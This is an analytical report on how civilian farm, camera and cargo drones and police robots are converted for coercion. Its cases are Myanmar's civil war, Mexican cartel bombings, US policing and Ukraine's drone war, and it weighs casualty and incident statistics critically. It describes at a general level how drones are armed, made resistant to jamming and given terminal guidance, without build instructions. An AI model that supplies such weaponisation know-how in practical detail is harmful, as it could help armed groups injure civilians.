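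Myanmar's resistance groups had access to Chinese farm drones, and some people already knew how to fly them. Arnold (2026), in *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, considers this pre-war experience a key reason the groups could start bombing within months. They also used DJI camera drones and small fixed-wing aircraft, ordered online and brought in from Thailand or China. Others built their own. Reuters' *Learning from Myanmar's rebels, junta builds new Chinese drone fleet* (2024) quotes a former long-distance bus driver whose unit bought components one at a time, learned from videos on social media and spent four to five months testing. Two engineering students founded another unit, which had grown to more than 50 members when AFP visited it (*High-impact 'drop bombs' retake the sky from Myanmar junta*, Oman Observer).

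The first reported attack came in December 2021, according to *The war from the sky* (2025), a study by ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide. Fighters used drones to scout, bomb checkpoints and bases, and cut supply lines. When they ran out of ammunition, some flew unarmed drones over army bunkers to wear down the soldiers inside. This coercion worked only because the soldiers had learned to expect armed drones.

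In October 2023 three ethnic armies, known as the Three Brotherhood Alliance, launched Operation 1027 in northern Shan State, near the Chinese border, where Myanmar's army had spent decades fortifying hilltops and towns. The alliance had been buying drones in China for months and also drew on the newer groups' experience. Its drone crews bombed the fortified positions repeatedly, disabling artillery and stopping counter-attacks while infantry surrounded the bases. Arnold calls farm drones the "dominant platform" in these attacks.

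Press accounts often call the waves "swarms", but what they describe is massed drones.

Estimates of how many bombs the alliance dropped range from 20,000 to 25,000, and neither figure comes from an independent count. The higher one comes from the head of the junta, Min Aung Hlaing, who gave it at a meeting on 29 November 2023, according to the Thanlwin Times. News agencies and pro-junta media repeated it. It would mean about 750 bombs a day for the first five weeks. Min Aung Hlaing had a motive to exaggerate because he was explaining why soldiers had abandoned their posts, and RFA's *In rare admission, junta chief acknowledges military losses in Shan state* notes that he also blamed unnamed foreign experts. Arnold gives "more than 20,000" as likely for the operation, and DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) gives a similar number. The scale was new for a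 rebel force, even if both estimates are far too high.

The victories had other causes too. The army was exhausted after almost three years of fighting on many fronts, and the three ethnic armies planned well together and used artillery they had captured from it. By the end of 2024, resistance groups had taken more than 40 per cent of the country. Drones gave them a way to attack from the air, which they had always lacked.

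### Myanmar's army copies its opponents

The army had owned a few military drones for years but paid little attention to cheap commercial ones until Operation 1027. An analyst with contacts in the military told Reuters that by early 2024 the army was buying thousands of Chinese commercial drones and fitting them with munitions made in Myanmar. Arnold dates the first batch, 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones, to the middle of that year.

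Two resistance fighters told Reuters they had shot down army drones apparently designed for spraying crops. One had "Boying" written on it. Boying is a Chinese company that makes autopilots, mainly for farm drones, so the label may identify only the maker of the autopilot. The company declined to comment. China's foreign ministry said the country takes a "prudent and responsible attitude" to exporting dual-use goods.

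Farm drones made up only part of the new fleet. Most of the army's drones were Chinese models that take off vertically, though its use of farm drones was growing, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a report by The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet. The army also bought reconnaissance drones with thermal cameras and received training from China and Russia.

The best statistics on the shift come from ACLED, which counts drone strike events rather than individual strikes. Twenty bombs dropped on the same outpost in one day count as one event. If soldiers and fighters are shooting at each other there at the time, ACLED records a battle instead of a drone strike event. A single campaign could therefore involve 20,000 bombs even though ACLED's total for the resistance from December 2021 to about May 2025 was just over 2,100 events. The army's total was more than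 570.

The rules also affect Myanmar's world ranking. ACLED ranks it third for drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia. Arnold uses the same data but ranks it second, because he treats the fighting in Ukraine and Russia as one war. ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* gives a later total for Myanmar of about 4,700 events, more than a third of them in battles.

In Myanmar, the army overtook resistance groups in monthly drone strikes in little more than a year, according to ACLED figures reported by DW. In January 2024 resistance groups carried out over 130 drone strike events and the army five or six. In February 2025 the army carried out nearly 50 and the resistance fewer than 40. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) uses a separate count, so its figures cannot extend ACLED's series, but it also attributes most drone strike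 events to the army, 40 of 55 in the first eight weeks of 2026.

One reason was that the army put stronger jammers around its main bases and sent portable ones into the field, and most resistance groups could not afford drones that resist jamming. One small group in Sagaing told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones. Arnold also blames the resistance groups' complacency. They kept using tactics that had worked in 2023 and did not adopt the fibre-optic drones then spreading in Ukraine.

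Supply was also a problem. In September 2024 the junta asked China to stop drones and parts from reaching the resistance, and by November China was restricting them. The price of a farm drone for combat rose from about $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250 in 2025. An expert interviewed by ACLED attributed the rise to closed border crossings, inflation, a weaker currency and lost sales channels. Zachary Abuza, who studies insurgencies in the region, told DW that China had slowed the trade but "certainly didn't stop it", since buyers could still find parts in the electronics markets of southern China.

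China's restrictions cannot have started the decline, because resistance drone strikes were already falling in early 2024. Part of that early fall may reflect how ACLED counts strikes. Resistance groups captured nearly a hundred towns in the first eight months of the year, and ACLED would have recorded drones used in those assaults as part of battles rather than as drone strikes. The restrictions probably made it harder for the resistance to recover once jamming had begun to hamper its drones. They also affected only the resistance. Su Mon Thant, who wrote the ACLED study, told DW that while a resistance group was trying to get two drones in three months, the army could order a thousand from China at once.

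In 2025 the army retook several important towns and roads. Drones helped, but so did tens of thousands of conscripts, more air strikes and Chinese diplomatic pressure on the ethnic armies. By August the army had still not recovered most of the towns it had lost in 2024. Arnold doubts that drones are much use for controlling large rural areas.

By mid-2025, ACLED had linked at least 191 deaths to the army's drone strikes, and at least 158 of the dead were civilians. The true proportion of civilians may be lower, because the data leave out drone strikes during battles, where more of the dead would be fighters. In early 2026, according to Myanmar Peace Monitor, 26 of the army's 40 drone strike events hit civilians, camps for displaced people, hospitals or schools. Resistance drones have harmed civilians too. In November 2023 the army jammed one carrying a bomb over the town of Muse, and the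 drone crashed into a monastery, destroying it and injuring a novice monk.

Neither side in Myanmar has secured control of the air at low altitude. Resistance officials told Karen News in November 2026 that the army had started using FPV drones near the Thai border, after stray artillery shells landed in Thailand and drew warnings from Bangkok (*Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses*, 2026). Resistance groups keep attacking the helicopters that supply isolated garrisons. The Midgard OSINT Review finds the pattern of attacks credible across three regions but has low confidence in individual damage claims (*Myanmar's resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone*, 2026).

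### Cargo drones

Armies can use delivery drones to carry supplies. In September 2026 Myanmar's army was flying food and ammunition to a besieged air-defence base with eight-rotor drones, according to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*. The Arakan Army, one of the three groups behind Operation 1027, brought some of them down by electronic means, so jamming now works against the army as well. The supply flights were unarmed, but they helped the garrison keep fighting.

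A delivery drone can easily be turned into a bomber, because dropping a parcel and dropping a munition are similar tasks. According to Litnarovych, the Russian company Dronaks advertises a heavy transport drone that uses the same release system for cargo and anti-tank mines. The Insider's *Four rotors and a prayer* describes other Russian start-ups that sell to the armed forces while presenting themselves as civilian businesses, including in delivery. Supercam promotes its drones for farming and industry but also supplies machines used in combat. The Insider cites a local report that the company bought a shopping centre in Ryazan to expand production.

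There is less evidence about the Western and Chinese cargo drones that come up most often in this debate. The Australian company SYPAQ developed the Corvo, a cardboard aircraft, with the Australian Army to carry supplies to soldiers, though it is sometimes mistaken for a civilian delivery drone. Australia sent it to Ukraine as military aid in 2023. That August, Ukraine's ambassador to Australia said that Ukrainian forces had used the drones to attack an airfield in Kursk, Russia. If that is correct, they converted a military supply drone, rather than a civilian product, into a weapon.

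The Ultra, a fixed-wing cargo aircraft made by the British company Windracers, carried post to a Scottish island in trials with Royal Mail. It has since gone to Ukraine, but that does not establish that anyone has armed it. DJI's FlyCart multirotors can lift about as much as a large crop-spraying drone, so they could plausibly be converted to carry weapons, but their lifting capacity is not evidence that anyone has done so.

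### Who made the change, and what it took

The cases differ most in the part played by the manufacturer.

| Case | Who made the change | Did the maker agree? | What the drone needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaha RMAX in China | No known conversion | Yamaha made the sales but denied breaking the law | Nothing for surveillance |
| Ukrainian sprayers, 2022 | Soldiers and engineers | Unknown | A way to carry and release munitions, and a better radio link |
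| Vampire and Nemesis | Their own developers | Yes | Nothing, as the developers designed them for war |
| Russia's Buran and MiS-35 | Unclear, possibly the makers | Unclear | Adaptation to carry explosives |
| Myanmar's resistance | Fighters and volunteers | DJI did not respond to Reuters | Munitions and a way to release them |
| Myanmar's army | The army | Boying declined to comment | Munitions made in Myanmar |
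| SYPAQ Corvo in Ukraine | Ukrainian forces, by their ambassador's account | SYPAQ supplied it for military use | Explosives |

Farm drones could already lift a useful weight and hold it steady, which was the hardest mechanical problem in arming them. People with no military background could manage the rest of the mechanical work, and Mexican cartels have since armed farm drones too. Keeping control of the drones at long range or under jamming was much harder. Ukrainian developers needed new communications to fly beyond the first few kilometres, and resistance groups in Myanmar lost their lead largely because they could not keep up with the jammers.

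A manufacturer's objection would have done little to stop the former bus driver's unit, which bought the parts for its drone from ordinary sellers. It might have had more effect on Myanmar's army, a single customer that was buying farm drones by the thousand during a civil war.

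## How have criminals and police used civilian drones and robots to coerce people?

Mexico's drug cartels fly many of the same kinds of drones as the fighters in Myanmar, but use them mostly against villagers, local self-defence groups and rival gangs. Police can lawfully coerce people, and some forces have done so with robots or drones they had bought for other purposes.

### From lookouts to bombs in Mexico

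Mexican crime groups have used drones since the early 2010s, according to *Looming & Lethal* (2024), a study by the Dutch security institute HCSS. They began with scouting, because gangs already paid lookouts to watch roads and report strangers, and a camera drone could do some of that work from above. The people they watched included police, rivals and whole local populations, according to Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future*. Gangs also used drones to carry drugs across the border and phones into prisons.

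An early sign of drone bombing came in October 2017, when federal police stopped a vehicle in Guanajuato, arrested four men and found a drone fitted with an explosive (Bunker and Sullivan, 2017, *Mexican Cartel Tactical Note #35*). In April 2021, a drone injured two police officers near Aguililla, in Michoacán. *Mexican Cartel Tactical Note #49* (Bunker and Sullivan, 2021) describes this as only the fifth documented incident and the first to hurt anyone. The true number was probably higher, because families in Aguililla had been reporting bomb-carrying drones over their homes since early that year, according to The Yucatan Times.

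The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has used armed drones more than any other criminal group. NCTC (2025), the US government's counterterrorism centre, believes that the cartel has a trained group of drone operators and probably began arming drones in about 2021. Mexico's army admitted in August 2024 that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers, according to KEDT (2026), a Texas public broadcaster. In October 2025 explosive drones hit the state prosecutor's compound in Tijuana, damaging vehicles but killing nobody. The attack showed that the cartel could reach a heavily protected building.

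Farm drone use is less well documented among cartels than in Myanmar. *Narco-drones* (2025), a post on the Catalan government blog Notes de Seguretat, reports that drones seized by Mexico's army show some groups flying basic models that cost about $700, while richer ones such as the Jalisco cartel have high-end crop sprayers. A seized sprayer proves that a cartel owned one, but not how many bombs it dropped, and most descriptions of the attacks involve small commercial drones.

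### Counting the attacks

Press reports in 2026 often rely on a count of cartel drone attacks by NCITE, a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) attributes 221 armed drone incidents to cartels or other criminal groups. Twenty-seven of these, about one in eight, were fatal and killed 77 people in all (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

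Doctor and colleagues worked from public information, including ACLED's data, which count events rather than bombs. Recorded incidents involving La Nueva Familia Michoacana, a cartel active in Guerrero and Michoacán, rose from 6 in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and fell to 2 in 2025. However, 15 of the 20 incidents in 2024 took place within 72 hours in March. Without those three days, the 2024 total would be 5. The number of explosives used in that campaign is uncertain. The written count gives more than 20, while Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), a summary of an NCITE webinar, gives more than 40.

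NCITE's count must miss many attacks. In *With drones and IEDs, Mexico's cartels adopt arms of modern war*, a New York Times report from Michoacán, Villegas found that many of the villages caught in the fighting have no phone service and that residents fear reprisals for talking. Officials and journalists also tend to record bombs from drones simply as improvised explosive devices, according to Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions*, so researchers cannot always tell them from mines. In April 2025 Mexican authorities seized 2,889 drone munitions in one operation in Sinaloa, 13 times the number of incidents that NCITE found in five years. Some of those munitions might never have been used, but a stockpile that large suggests more than a few dozen attacks a year. Another article in Small Wars Journal cites more than 260 explosive drone attacks by 2023,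 which is more than NCITE's total for the whole period.

Small reporting errors add to the problem. *Atacan con siete drones explosivos a fuerzas de seguridad* (Estrada, 2026) reported an attack on security forces in Chihuahua in November 2026. The headline mentions seven explosive drones, but the article describes at least seven explosives dropped from an unstated number of drones.

The count is a more reliable guide to where attacks happen than to how many there are. Most were in Michoacán and Guerrero, but attacks have since spread, including to regions on the US border. They had reached 17 states by December 2026, according to *Cárteles mexicanos usan drones para lanzar explosivos y transportar drogas* (Zarate, 2026).

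### Bombing as pressure

If most attacks kill nobody, the cartels may have a goal other than killing. Håvard Haugstvedt, who studies armed groups' use of drones, examined 44 documented incidents from 2017 to 2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026), Haugstvedt found that cartels hit civilians and private property far more often than the Islamic State or Yemen's Houthis, who mostly attack soldiers and police. Haugstvedt thinks cartels bomb farming communities to show who controls the territory and to weaken support for rivals. In this view, filming an attack and spreading the video matter almost as much as the explosion.

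The sample is small, but as in NCITE's larger one, the Jalisco cartel and La Familia Michoacana account for most of the incidents with a named perpetrator. Haugstvedt attributes 18 of the 44 incidents (41 per cent) to the Jalisco cartel and 14 (32 per cent) to La Familia Michoacana. In NCITE's data, their shares are 49 and 33 per cent of the 85 incidents with a named perpetrator, and 19 and 13 per cent of all 221 incidents.

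Several cases closely fit Haugstvedt's account. El Huaso (2025), in *Security Forces Arrest Drone Operators in Apatzingán, Michoacán*, reported that in December 2025 Mexican forces arrested three men in Apatzingán whom the security secretary accused of belonging to a cell that dropped explosives from drones and extorted lime growers. The Latin Times reported that in 2026 residents of four communities on the Michoacán coast documented explosive attacks eight days in a row and said no authority had come to help.

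On 29 November 2026, drones bombed two communities in El Balcón, an area of collectively held land in the mountains of Guerrero. La Nueva Familia Michoacana had kidnapped eight members of the collective in September, and one was still missing, according to the journalist Deslandes (2026) in *Drone-bombing the biosphere*. Filiberto Velázquez, a Catholic priest who had been supporting the collective, was visiting when the bombs fell. He said that seven landed within an hour and one man was hurt (Galeana, 2026, *Atacan con bombas lanzadas desde drones a dos comunidades*). Footage recovered from one drone shows two bombs dropped on a house and six men running out.

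Brookings describes a harsher aim in parts of Michoacán, where the Jalisco cartel's rivals had close ties to the villages. The cartel bombed the area until the residents left, rather than trying to win them over. Brookings says this drove out tens of thousands of people. Villegas, citing rights groups, reports more than 2,000 people displaced in the state in nearly two years. The two figures may cover different periods, and neither separates people who fled drones from those who fled gunmen or mines, which all arrived together in El Guayabo, a village that Villegas visited.

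Haugstvedt's reading is convincing for extortion and the emptying of villages, but needs more caution as a general explanation. A bomb that hits a house during a battle between cartels may be a warning to the village, a miss, or an attack on a gunman inside. Cartels also publicise the attacks they want people to fear, so those are the most likely to appear in a sample of documented cases.

### Illegal flights and attacks in the United States

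The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) knew of no cartel drone attack inside the United States when it reviewed the threat in 2025, but cartels do send drones there. An American general told Congress in March 2024 that about 1,000 a month crossed from Mexico to watch law enforcement or carry drugs. These flights are crimes but not attacks, though public warnings often mention the two together.

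In September 2026 the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington think tank, published *A Clear and Present Danger*, a report on malicious drones. *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a critical blog essay, summarizes its main figures. The National Football League reported 2,800 drone incursions around its stadiums in the 2025 season, New York's police logged about 23,000 illegal flights a month, and officers seized more than 700 drones during the football World Cup that summer. PERF's director, Chuck Wexler, warned against mistaking "the absence of an attack for the absence of a threat" and compared the danger to the failure of imagination before the September 2001 attacks.

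However, PERF had no reports that anyone had armed the World Cup drones, and it acknowledged that the United States had not suffered even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere. An FBI official told its meeting that about 99.5 per cent of the drone pilots agents encounter are "careless and clueless".

The New York figure reflects the city's rules more than danger, as SmarterArticles points out. The city bans most drone take-offs and landings, so the total includes harmless flights made without a permit, such as a teenager filming a sunset from a roof. The stadium figures are also a weak measure of danger. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental*, an analysis from another Washington think tank, reports that incursions rose from about a dozen in 2017 to 2,845 in 2023 and concludes that "volume is not danger". Since 2021 every stadium in the league has had to use drone-detection equipment,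 which must account for some of the rise. The total stayed almost flat between 2023 and 2025.

The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones near World Cup venues, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*. The bureau's director said some pilots had "criminal intentions", as Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a 'forcing function' for drone security* (2026) reports. Few cases seem to support this claim. In the first days in Kansas City, agents seized 16 drones, issued at least five federal criminal citations and arrested one person, who already had outstanding warrants, according to Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* (2026).

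PERF's stronger argument is that police should prepare. Where thousands of harmless pilots break the rules, officers will struggle to pick out the one who means harm, and Wexler saw drones in Ukraine that emit little or no radio signal to detect. In *The White House drone plot is a warning law enforcement can't ignore*, Goldenberg (2026) cites an alleged plot against a June 2026 event to argue that police lack training and detection equipment. A rare attack could still kill many people, so the lack of one so far is a poor reason not to prepare. Police leaders have been giving such warnings for years. PERF's *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026) recalls that a New York police official said at a similar meeting in 2019 that drones kept him up at night. New York's police commissioner said much the same in the 2026 report. Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment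 to police, supports the series in which the report appeared.

Some people use unarmed drones to frighten others, and those flights are neither careless nor attacks. Police1's *What happens when a drone stalks you* (2025) describes a woman in Rockingham County, Virginia, whose fight against a stalker's drone ended in a conviction. That flight was more threatening to the person underneath than most of the 23,000 flights in New York's monthly total.

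### Police robots and drones with new jobs

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, then held out in a college building. After hours of failed negotiation, officers fitted an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to the gunman and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot. The police chief said that other options would have exposed officers to grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge anyone.

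The robot's makers built it to keep people away from bombs, and police deliberately converted it to kill. Mission creep would occur only if police later turned this emergency improvisation into a standing power.

San Francisco nearly let its police kill with robots too. A California law requires police to seek approval for their military-style equipment, so in November 2022 the city's force submitted a written policy to the Board of Supervisors. It would have let officers use robots to kill as a last resort when lives were at risk. The force already owned the robots, for jobs such as bomb disposal. The board approved the policy 8 to 3, but a week later, after protests, it reversed itself, barred lethal use and sent the question back to a committee. Because of the approval rule, San Francisco debated lethal use before it happened, which Dallas did not. In March 2024 the city's voters gave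 police more freedom to fly drones, for pursuits and investigations rather than for force.

Israeli forces used tear-gas drones against Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border in 2018, and Israeli police dropped tear gas from a drone at Jerusalem's al-Aqsa mosque compound in 2022. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi. Some farmers flew kites to try to bring the drones down, and officials in neighbouring Punjab objected that the drones had crossed into their state. Drones can carry tear gas past barricades to people far from any officer, and the gas affects everyone near where it lands, including people who have not been violent.

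Axon, the American maker of the Taser stun gun, announced a Taser-armed drone in June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Most of its ethics board had already advised against even a small police trial. Axon paused the project within days, and nine of the board's twelve members resigned. The company has since bought a maker of indoor police drones.

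A Texas company, which reports call both Campus Guardian Angel and Mithril Defense, has taken a similar idea into schools. Its pizza-sized drones sit in boxes in the corridors, and remote pilots fly them at an attacker to distract, pepper-spray or ram the person. *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Central Florida Public Media, 2025) reports that the chief executive traced the idea to conversations with Ukrainian soldiers. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, Education Week, 2026) describes the drones as "swarming" the attacker, but they are massed drones rather than a swarm because a pilot flies each one.

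The plan has moved more slowly than the company hoped. The Texas Tribune reported that systems in three Florida schools were expected to be working by the end of March 2026. In May, Blad found eight schools in Florida and Georgia still preparing. The first, with 1,700 students, planned to install 39 drones. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a ninth school, in Colorado. The Georgia trial is due to run until June 2027, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*. The method remains unproven, and school shootings are rare enough that a trial in nine schools may never test it against a real attacker. The trial is more likely to show whether anyone proposes using the drones for fights or intruders once they are installed.

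### How rescue technology reaches police and borders

A rescue system can become coercive even if no one arms the drones or changes them in any other way. In the study of drone swarms in disaster response introduced earlier, Longo argues that datasets, algorithms, ways of buying equipment and working habits can pass from emergency services to police, border guards and armies.

A fire service might use a swarm to find people after a flood. The drones record where people are and how they move, and the software marks those who seem to need help. Longo warns that flood maps could end up in border surveillance, and software for spotting vulnerable people could be used to pick out "suspicious" ones. The software would need very little rewriting, since it would detect the same warm shape on a riverbank at night whether a rescuer wants to save that person from a flood or a guard may want to stop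 them at a border. Longo therefore asks developers who defines the labels their systems attach to people, and whether one system should look for both victims and enemy forces.

Joint procurement can widen the use further. A fire service that cannot afford the swarm alone may share the cost with the police, and the contract will then specify a system that suits both. Longo also cites research on how promoters of civilian drones have stressed search and rescue, partly to calm worries about military links. People may accept a drone for rescue without agreeing to its other uses, and critics of the system can seem to be objecting to rescue.

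The last way that coercive uses develop is through routine. Longo describes how design choices for an operator's screen become part of procedures and training, until staff treat them as the normal way to work. The use of operators' own data can also become routine. A system that measures their fatigue so that the swarm can take over some tasks may end up informing decisions about promotion or discipline.

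Longo's study selectively reviews other research, so it explains how such shifts could happen but cannot show how often they do. New York's ordinary police drones are one example. The city's police introduced 14 drones in 2018 and listed search and rescue, hostage situations and large events among their uses. Before the Labor Day weekend of 2023, the department announced that it would also send drones to check complaints about crowded backyard parties.

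According to Security Informed, a white paper from a Rutgers University policing centre and two partner bodies credits drones with saving lives and helping short-staffed departments, and dismisses civil-liberties fears as largely speculative or anecdotal. The benefits may well be real, but they do not answer Longo's concern. The same drone can find a missing child and later hover over a garden party, and its success in finding the child makes it harder for the neighbours to object.

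## How does one added capability lead to the next?

New York's police used their drones for new tasks without modifying them much, while soldiers and armed groups have mostly modified theirs, adding one capability at a time. Each addition tended to solve one problem and expose another.

### The usual sequence

Camera drones let crews watch targets they had no weapon to hit, so crews made drones carry and drop explosives. Both armies in Ukraine then pulled their tanks and guns back from the front, and crews needed more range to reach them. Longer flights depended on the radio link for longer, which gave the enemy more chance to jam it, so crews turned to cables and to terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch. With that software, it became more realistic for one person to run several drones at once.

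Armies have not always followed this order. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an interview study for the Australian Army's research centre, calls the development "neither linear nor predictable". Ukrainian brigades were organising night supply flights by 2024, long after they had started dropping explosives. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates Ukraine's demonstration of drones with machine vision to March 2024, the same month an expert first documented Russian drones on fibre-optic cables. Coordination has come last. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, found only small experiments with it.

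| Added capability | Related civilian function | Pressure behind it | Dated example | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Aerial filming | Gunners could not see where shells fell | Ukraine, from 2014 | OSW |
| Carrying a load | Crop spraying, parcel delivery | Crews could see targets but not hit them | Explosives in Ukraine, by 2015 | OSW |
| Releasing it | Dropping parcels, or bait for anglers | Crews wanted to use the drone again | Islamic State video, January 2017 | Rassler |
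| Longer range | Mobile phone networks, satellite internet | Targets moved away from the front | Strikes on Russian air bases, June 2025 | Combating Terrorism Center |
| Resistance to jamming | Fibre-optic communications | Jammers cut the radio link | Russian cable-guided drones, March 2024 | Molloy |
| Terminal guidance | Cameras that follow a moving subject | Pilots lost control near the target | Ukrainian demonstration, March 2024 | Institute for the Study of War |
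| Coordination | Fleets that share out spraying or searching | Each drone needed too many people | Small experiments, by March 2025 | CSIS |

A new capability can also make an old one more useful. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reported that crews were increasingly using large drones to carry FPV drones towards their targets, so the large drones' ability to lift a load extended the FPV drones' range. Ukraine's heavy multirotors already carried bombs and relayed radio signals when Russian forces captured one with what looked like a guided munition. The War Zone's *Ukraine’s “Baba Yaga” Drones Now Appear Capable Of Launching Guided Munitions* points out that such a weapon would let the drone attack without hovering over its target. The evidence that these drones can launch guided munitions comes from photographs of one aircraft.

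### Four drivers

The consumer market gave fighters better drones every year without any army paying for the research. The Combating Terrorism Center compares two DJI camera drones. The Phantom of 2013 cost $629, flew for 15 minutes and had a range of 300 metres. The Mavic 4 Pro of 2025 costs under $2,500, flies for 51 minutes and has a range of more than 32 kilometres. Adjusted for inflation, the newer drone costs almost three times as much and has about a hundred times the range.

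Low prices alone have not made drone attacks common. The same article notes that there are millions of drone users and finds it surprising that there have not been more attacks like one in the United States in 2019, when a man bombed his former girlfriend's house. Attacks may be becoming more common, however. The Lowy Institute's *The ungoverned sky* finds that violent plots using drones have increased sharply over five years, with extremists taking inspiration from the battlefield. Shops had been selling capable drones for years before that increase, so the example of war probably mattered more than another fall in price.

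Open software let builders start with a working autopilot. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare* reports that the overwhelming majority of drones on both sides in Ukraine rely on open-source programs such as Betaflight. The Verge's *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes* reported that footage of the June 2025 attack on Russian air bases showed ArduPilot, an open autopilot program almost 20 years old. Jason Short, one of its creators, wrote, "I just wanted to make flying robots." The Robot Operating System, a civilian toolkit, also now has a military version, according to Righetti and Boulanin. Builders also share instructions. *How open knowledge in cyberspace fuels drone weaponization* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, describes tutorials and open designs that reach young people in drone-making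 communities.

The Mavic does not fit this explanation, because its software is closed and it still became the standard scout for small units in Ukraine. Openness also seems to matter less at the later steps. Ukrainian developers often build terminal guidance from open image-recognition tools, but they encrypt the finished product. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software takes much longer to copy.

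Opponents also copy each other, sometimes quickly. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, documented Russia's cable-guided drones on 7 March 2024, and Molloy reports that Ukrainians had replicated them a week later. Russia, in turn, copied Ukraine's use of terminal guidance. Its developers tested a comparable drone in June 2024, three months after Ukraine's demonstration, and announced serial production in May 2025. According to the Atlantic Council, cable-guided drones have since spread beyond the war, reportedly to Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and China's army.

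The one-week figure must refer to a prototype. OSW reports that Ukrainian forces successfully tested cable-guided drones in March 2025 and received the first ones in April, so supplying the copy took about a year. Some copies take much longer. Russia was still short of heavy bomber drones more than three years after Ukraine began using them.

Military money has drawn in firms that began with civilian customers. In 2014 the American drone maker Skydio developed tracking software for consumer drones, which people used to film athletes. The company later adapted the software to recognise military targets. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024, and it has sent about 1,000 drones there, mainly for reconnaissance. The Ukrainian company Respeecher, which made synthetic voices for Hollywood, now helps to identify incoming drones and missiles by their sound. The rewards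 can be large. OSW reports that Ukraine's drone industry lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022 and made a profit of more than 13.8 billion in 2024.

Money explains the growth of Ukraine's drone industry much better than its origin, because volunteers started before the state bought many drones. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, warns that technology proven in civilian life is not automatically ready for defence. A military order does not guarantee a useful drone either. Skydio designed its earlier X2 around American military requirements from the early 2010s, and Russian jamming defeated it.

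### How jamming increased the demand for autonomy

A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands by transmitting a strong signal on the drone's frequencies. Russian forces put small jammers around valuable equipment, so a pilot could fly most of the way and then lose control just before reaching the target.

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent for most FPV units and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. The official named jamming as the main cause and predicted a hit rate of about 80 per cent for drones with AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor. OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75 per cent of both sides' drones that year, and a claim that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. These figures conflict unless the accuracy claim leaves out drones that never got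 near their targets.

To get around jamming, some manufacturers replaced the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it had built such a drone in 2022, but 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. OSW dates the first Ukrainian models to 2023 and says the armed forces dropped the idea in favour of AI, but Russia developed it further.

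OSW says Russia began using cable-guided drones in the summer of 2024, while the Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, says it began that spring. Beskrestnov's report supports the earlier date, and OSW may be describing the first regular use. Russia was using the drones in large numbers by early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region.

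Cable-guided drones quickly reduced the value of both armies' jammers. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that both sides had invested heavily in electronic warfare in 2024, and that the new drones threatened to make it obsolete. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable-guided drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. However, the cable can snag or tear, and its weight reduces the payload a drone can carry. A commander quoted by IMechE, the British engineering institution, put the drones' chance of hitting a target at 50 per cent.

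The other answer to jamming was to let the drone finish the flight itself. Ukrainian technologists were turning to autonomy by 2023, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How autonomous drone warfare is emerging in Ukraine* (2026). With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen and the onboard computer follows its image. If a jammer then cuts the radio link, the drone can continue towards the target. CSIS reports that this kind of navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

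Those two results are the same finding, since a success rate of about one in eight implies about eight drones per hit. They come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a product to sell. A "success" also means that the drone reached roughly the right place, which may not be enough to destroy a tank. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the number it produced that year, so the high rate applied to only a small part of the fleet. In October 2025 OSW still thought the technology needed more work before wide use. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that fully autonomous weapons remain immature and often perform below expectations.

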